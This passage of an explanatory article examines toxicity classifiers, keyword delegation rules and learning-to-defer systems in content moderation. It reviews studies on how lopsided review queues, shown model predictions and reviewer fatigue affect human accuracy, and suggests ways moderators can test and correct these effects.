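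The audits make this plausible. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four systems, which handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless comments with reclaimed slurs. The systems had probably seen plenty of friendly swearing during training, but few affectionate uses of slurs. This fits the success of "fuck" as a delegation rule on Wikipedia. But when the rule is a reclaimed slur, the classifier's decision may depend on the same word as the rule.

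When the keyword list and the classifier make the same mistakes, requiring both to flag a comment offers little protection. In the English test, the keyword list and the toxicity classifier each flagged just over half of the harmless comments. Both would flag about 27% of these comments if their mistakes were independent, and about 52% if their mistakes overlapped completely. The researchers did not report the overlap, but they found that the keyword list's false alarms came largely from words that name groups, and that the commercial services relied on such words too.

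Participants in the delegation experiment often chose such words. In all eight groups, the ten most popular rules included slurs against Black or gay people. The false report against the Pakistani gamer shows how a classifier can get someone punished for mentioning a slur against their own community, but not how common such mistakes are.

The choice of words also determines whom the system protects. On Reddit, slurs against Hispanic and Chinese people were among the ten most popular rules only in the manual group, where 30% of participants chose each. If a team's list leaves out insults aimed at one group, abuse of that group goes unreported unless it contains another listed word, and precision doesn't measure these misses.

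Delegation rules may concentrate mistakes on particular groups, but this is an untested inference. None of these audits applied delegation rules, and the delegation experiment did not compare groups of people. Researchers could test the inference by applying the participants' rules and the classifier to CivilComments, where annotators have marked the groups mentioned in many of the comments, and then comparing false reports and missed abuse for each group with and without the rules.

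### How moderators could avoid the problem

People can also use conditions to protect a group, which a confidence threshold can't do if the classifier is confidently wrong about that group. In the first example, group B might consist of comments containing a certain reclaimed slur. Moderators who know that the classifier misreads the word could review all 100 of these comments and use their other 100 reviews on group A.

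If moderators find mistakes in those reviews at the same rate as before, they will catch about 44 of group A's 90. Assuming the moderators make no mistakes of their own, accuracy would be about 95% for group A and 100% for group B. Overall accuracy would be 95.4%, slightly higher than the 95% the system reached when it chose the 200 comments by confidence. The team would make the system fairer without extra work or lost accuracy, but only because it knew about the weakness in advance.

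Moderators can find such weaknesses by reading the mistakes in their samples as well as counting them. In the forum with slur rules, a random sample of 100 reports would contain about ten false ones, and about nine of those would be by gay members. A moderator who noticed this could drop the word or send every report that contains it to a person.

But the moderator has to recognize the mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues summarize research by Sap and others, which found that the more strongly people held racist beliefs, the less often they judged anti-Black language toxic and the more often they judged African American English toxic. A reviewer with such beliefs could approve a biased rule because its verdicts look right to them. In another study by Sap and others, people were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. It might therefore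 help to show reviewers the surrounding conversation, or to ask members of the affected group to judge some of the sample.

Measuring differences between groups takes much larger samples. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has the same 10% error rate for ten groups, and a team checks 100 cases from each, chance alone will produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. To have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate ten points higher than the others, the team needs about 200 cases per group. For a difference of five points, it needs about 800. The team needs this many harmless comments per group to compare false alarms, plus the same number of toxic comments to compare misses. Most volunteer teams could not label so many, so this check is more realistic for the companies that develop the classifiers.

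## What happens to the people who get the remaining cases?

Developers of handover systems usually assume that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on how the case reached them. They collect people's answers without any AI involved and use them to predict how well people will do on the cases the model hands over. This can show whether the remaining cases are harder or easier than average, but not whether people judge the same case differently once they know that a model handed it over, or once the cases around it have changed.

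### Handovers can fill a queue with one kind of case

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined whether handover systems send people a lopsided mix of cases, and whether such a mix makes people less accurate. They tested three handover methods at 90% coverage, so people would get about a tenth of the cases. One used a confidence threshold, one compared the model's confidence with an estimate of the person's, and one trained the classifier and the handover decision together.

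In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The three methods handed over between 38% and 48% of the images in this rare class, while a method that ignored class would have handed over about 10%. Models tend to be less confident about classes that were rare in their training data. Even so, if collapsed lungs also made up 3.2% of the test images, they would account for only about 12% to 15% of the images reviewers received.

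In three other datasets, the researchers made one class rare in the training data by removing examples of it, then retrained the systems. The table shows that class's share of the cases handed to people before and after this change.

| Handover method | Galaxy images | Hate speech | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 53% to 91% | 47% to 92% | 7% to 27% |
| Compared confidence | 46% to 67% | 50% to 90% | 7% to 33% |
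| Trained together | 51% to 90% | 47% to 93% | 6% to 30% |

The hate speech data had three classes and the everyday objects data had ten, so even a 30% share is high for the objects. The researchers changed only the training data, so the class was rare in training but not among the cases the systems later received. The same could happen on a forum where members often write a kind of comment that was rare in the classifier's training data.

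### People did worst on the galaxies they saw most

For the second part, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. One of the systems had handed over all of these images, and participants were told this in the instructions. One group saw equal numbers of both types, one saw 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, and one saw the reverse. The images for all groups came from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed in the mix of types but not in the difficulty of the galaxies. Participants didn't see the model's prediction or learn whether their answers were right.

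| Group | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.) People were least accurate on whichever type of galaxy was most common in their queue. For smooth galaxies, the drop in accuracy from 72% to 62% was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the rise from 72% to 79% was not (p = 0.124, corrected for multiple comparisons).

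Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower in both lopsided groups, but the main effect of the mix was not significant (p = 0.735). The main effect roughly compares the groups as if everyone had seen equal numbers of both types of galaxy, and averaged that way, accuracy was about 75%, 74% and 72%. The interaction was significant (p < 0.001), meaning that the effect of the mix depended on the type of galaxy. When Pesenti and colleagues left the type of galaxy out of the analysis, the difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.007). For someone running a review queue, the raw accuracy matters more, because reviewers with a lopsided queue spend most of their time on the type they judge worst.

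### Did people expect a more even mix?

In the galaxy experiment, people were best at the rare type, which is the opposite of what one would expect from research on visual search. People who look for something that appears in at most a tenth of images, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, tend to miss it when it does appear.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. Students taking a multiple-choice test sometimes become suspicious after answering "B" many times in a row, and change a correct answer. Someone who has just called eight galaxies smooth may likewise feel that a non-smooth one is due.

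The published accuracies fit this idea. In the group where 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If they had judged each type as accurately as the group with an even mix, they would have done so about 67% of the time. In the group where 10% were smooth, people answered "smooth" about 40% of the time, while the same calculation gives 27%. Both groups' answers were closer to an even split than the calculated rates. But expectation isn't the only possible cause, since a slight irregularity may stand out more after dozens of smooth galaxies.

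To test their explanation, the researchers looked at the moments when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, each additional identical answer before the switch lowered the odds that the new answer was right, by about 8% in one group and 5% in the other. It did not lower the odds in the group with an even mix. The researchers' original hypothesis was only that a lopsided mix would affect people's decisions. They call the follow-up analysis of streaks exploratory and its results inconclusive.

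The same pattern could also appear even if nobody reacted to streaks. In the mostly smooth group, so few galaxies were non-smooth that people were right only about 20% of the time when they answered "non-smooth", compared with about 98% when they answered "smooth". Long streaks in that group were more often streaks of "smooth", so people who ended one were more often switching to the answer that was usually wrong. The drop in accuracy on the common type is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

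The experiment also lasted only about ten minutes, and its participants had no special training. Accuracy didn't change significantly between the first, middle and last 50 images, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Experienced reviewers, or people who regularly find out whether they were right, might adjust to the mix of cases.

### A well-chosen queue can suit people better

An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people to identify the object in each of 20 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories such as "bear" and "boat". Their system was the kind that compares confidence.

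One group received images that they knew an AI had handed over. A second group also received handed-over images but wasn't told that an AI was involved. A control group received images picked at random from the full test set.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed-over images, informed | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Handed-over images, not informed | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
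| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The model alone would have been right on 60% of the images it handed over and on 75.8% of the whole test set. People and the model together reached 80.0%, better than either alone. These figures imply that the model handed over about 17% of the images.

The 17-point gap between the groups comes mostly from the choice of images. The system selected images that people find easy for one group to judge, while the control group judged different images. So the experiment shows that a system can find cases that suit people, but it doesn't show that people did better on any given image because a model had delegated it to them. Hemmer and colleagues argue that people performed better partly because they were more confident in their own ability. But participants rated their confidence after the task, so they may have felt capable because the images had been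 easy.

This is compatible with the galaxy experiment, because Hemmer and colleagues changed which images people saw, while Pesenti and colleagues kept the images comparable and changed the mix of categories. Hemmer and colleagues' task also had 16 categories, so long runs of the same answer were probably rarer. Pesenti and colleagues found that the compared-confidence method produced a less lopsided queue of galaxies than the other methods did, but its hate speech queue was almost as lopsided as theirs.

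### Should reviewers see the model's prediction?

A system could tell reviewers that the model handed a case over, what the model would have predicted, both or neither. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti to compare all four options. Reviewers had to decide whether each photograph showed an animal. The system would hand over about 1% of the photographs, which could cut the number needing human review from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000.

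Each of 198 people judged 80 handed-over photographs, 20 with each kind of message. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about half of them.

| Average accuracy | Told of the handover | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Prediction shown | about 59% | about 57% |

People were more accurate when told that the model had handed over a photograph, but less accurate when shown its prediction. They did best when told only about the handover, scoring 3.5 points higher than with no message (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder on photographs they knew to be difficult, but the study didn't measure how long anyone looked.

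Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions swayed people more than correct ones did. When people saw no message about the handover, a correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction had less room to help. If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise accuracy overall only if the model was right on more than 63% of the handed-over cases (8.7/(5.1 + 8.7)). The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs that the system would actually hand over.

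Volunteers labeling the full collection had been right about 96% of the time, but participants did barely better than chance on the photographs the model got wrong. The reverse happened with the distorted images. A forum therefore shouldn't use its moderators' average accuracy to predict how they will do on the cases the classifier leaves to them.

Hemmer and colleagues found no benefit from telling people about the handover, but with roughly 65 people in each group they could easily have missed an improvement of 3.5 points. The message may also have meant less in their experiment because it applied to every image people labeled. In the wildlife experiment it marked only some photographs, which may have drawn people's effort toward those.

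The same message can do harm in another setting. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians used an AI system that made several predictions per patient and withheld some of them. Withholding predictions reduced some of the harm from inaccurate ones. But clinicians who were told that the system had withheld a prediction missed more conditions than they did without AI, and undertreated patients as a result. The effect appeared among clinicians new to AI but not among those experienced with it. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other tasks and levels of expertise, so a moderation team would have to test the messages on its own queue.

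### Systems that allow for tired reviewers

People's accuracy can also change during a session. Mou and Wynn cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. A handover system that doesn't account for this will keep sending difficult cases to someone whose accuracy has dropped.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system that counts how many cases a person has already handled. They assumed that the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. Only handed-over cases add to the count, so each handover after the warm-up makes later ones less reliable, and the system learns to hand over the cases where the person's attention matters most. On four sets of images, the system's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage,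 was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best alternative's.

The reviewers were simulated, and their mistakes followed the kind of fatigue curve that the system was designed for. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also simulated reviewers using a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and the system still did best. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and leaves out recovery during a session.

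Mou and Wynn's system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over time, without assuming a particular curve, and updates its estimate when it gets feedback on whether recent answers were right. They tested it on hate speech with three simulated moderators: one who got steadily worse, one who warmed up and then tired, and one who improved with practice. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points compared with a system that didn't account for time. But each sequence contained only ten tweets, and a simulated moderator's chance of being right didn't depend on the tweet.

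Mou and Wynn came closer to real behavior with everyday images, where they replayed three annotators' recorded answers in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. These annotators had worked without any handover system, so the replay can't show how people react to one. Mou and Wynn say their method needs to be validated with real moderators, and warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor workers.

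Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, go further and let the set of available reviewers change over time. Their system learns while it runs, and only from the decisions it makes, so when it keeps a case, it gets no information about what a reviewer would have said. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The upper bound on the average excess loss per case therefore halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. They tested the system on synthetic and existing datasets, setting the changes in reliability themselves.

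All three methods need some information about whether people's answers are right, either in advance or as the work goes on, and a volunteer forum rarely has it. They also model changes over time but not the effect of a lopsided mix of cases. A system could detect a drop in a moderator's accuracy without identifying its own choice of comments as the cause.

### The queue that delegation leaves behind

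None of these experiments used delegation rules, but such rules also change the mix of cases people see. Suppose the rule for "idiot" reports ten of the 100 comments in the invented forum, the forum hides those ten automatically, and moderators read the other 90. Only 11 of the 90 are toxic, so the toxic share falls from 20% to 12%. Better rules lower the share further because they remove more of the toxic comments.

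It is hard to predict which mistakes moderators would make. They will start to see abuse in harmless comments if they behave like the people who classified galaxies, or miss the few toxic ones if they behave like people screening luggage. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test this. The warning might reduce false alarms but cause moderators to miss more toxic comments, since they may read less carefully if they hear that almost everything is harmless. A team could find out by adding some comments whose labels it has already agreed on and counting both kinds of error.

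The forum may instead send the reported comments to moderators for approval. Most comments in that queue would be toxic, since about 94% of reports were correct for the rules that people wrote on Wikipedia. A random sample of reports drawn to check a good rule has the same imbalance. In the galaxy experiment, people whose images were 90% smooth called only 57% of them smooth. Moderators who made similar mistakes would estimate the precision of a 90% precise rule at 57% and might discard it. Comments are probably easier to judge than blurry galaxies, so the real error should be smaller. To reduce it, the team could mix in enough unreported comments to make the sample roughly half toxic, hide which comments the rule reported, and calculate precision from the reported ones alone. If moderators were as accurate as the galaxy group that saw an even mix, they would estimate the precision at about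 67%, which is closer but still too low, and they would have more comments to read.

The queue also affects whether moderators should see the classifier's verdict. If a forum sends them the comments that score close to 0.5, even a well-calibrated classifier will be right about only slightly more than half of them. In the wildlife experiment, showing predictions would have started to help at 63% accuracy. For reports from a precise delegation rule, the verdict is usually right, so showing it could save time, except when moderators are checking the rule itself.
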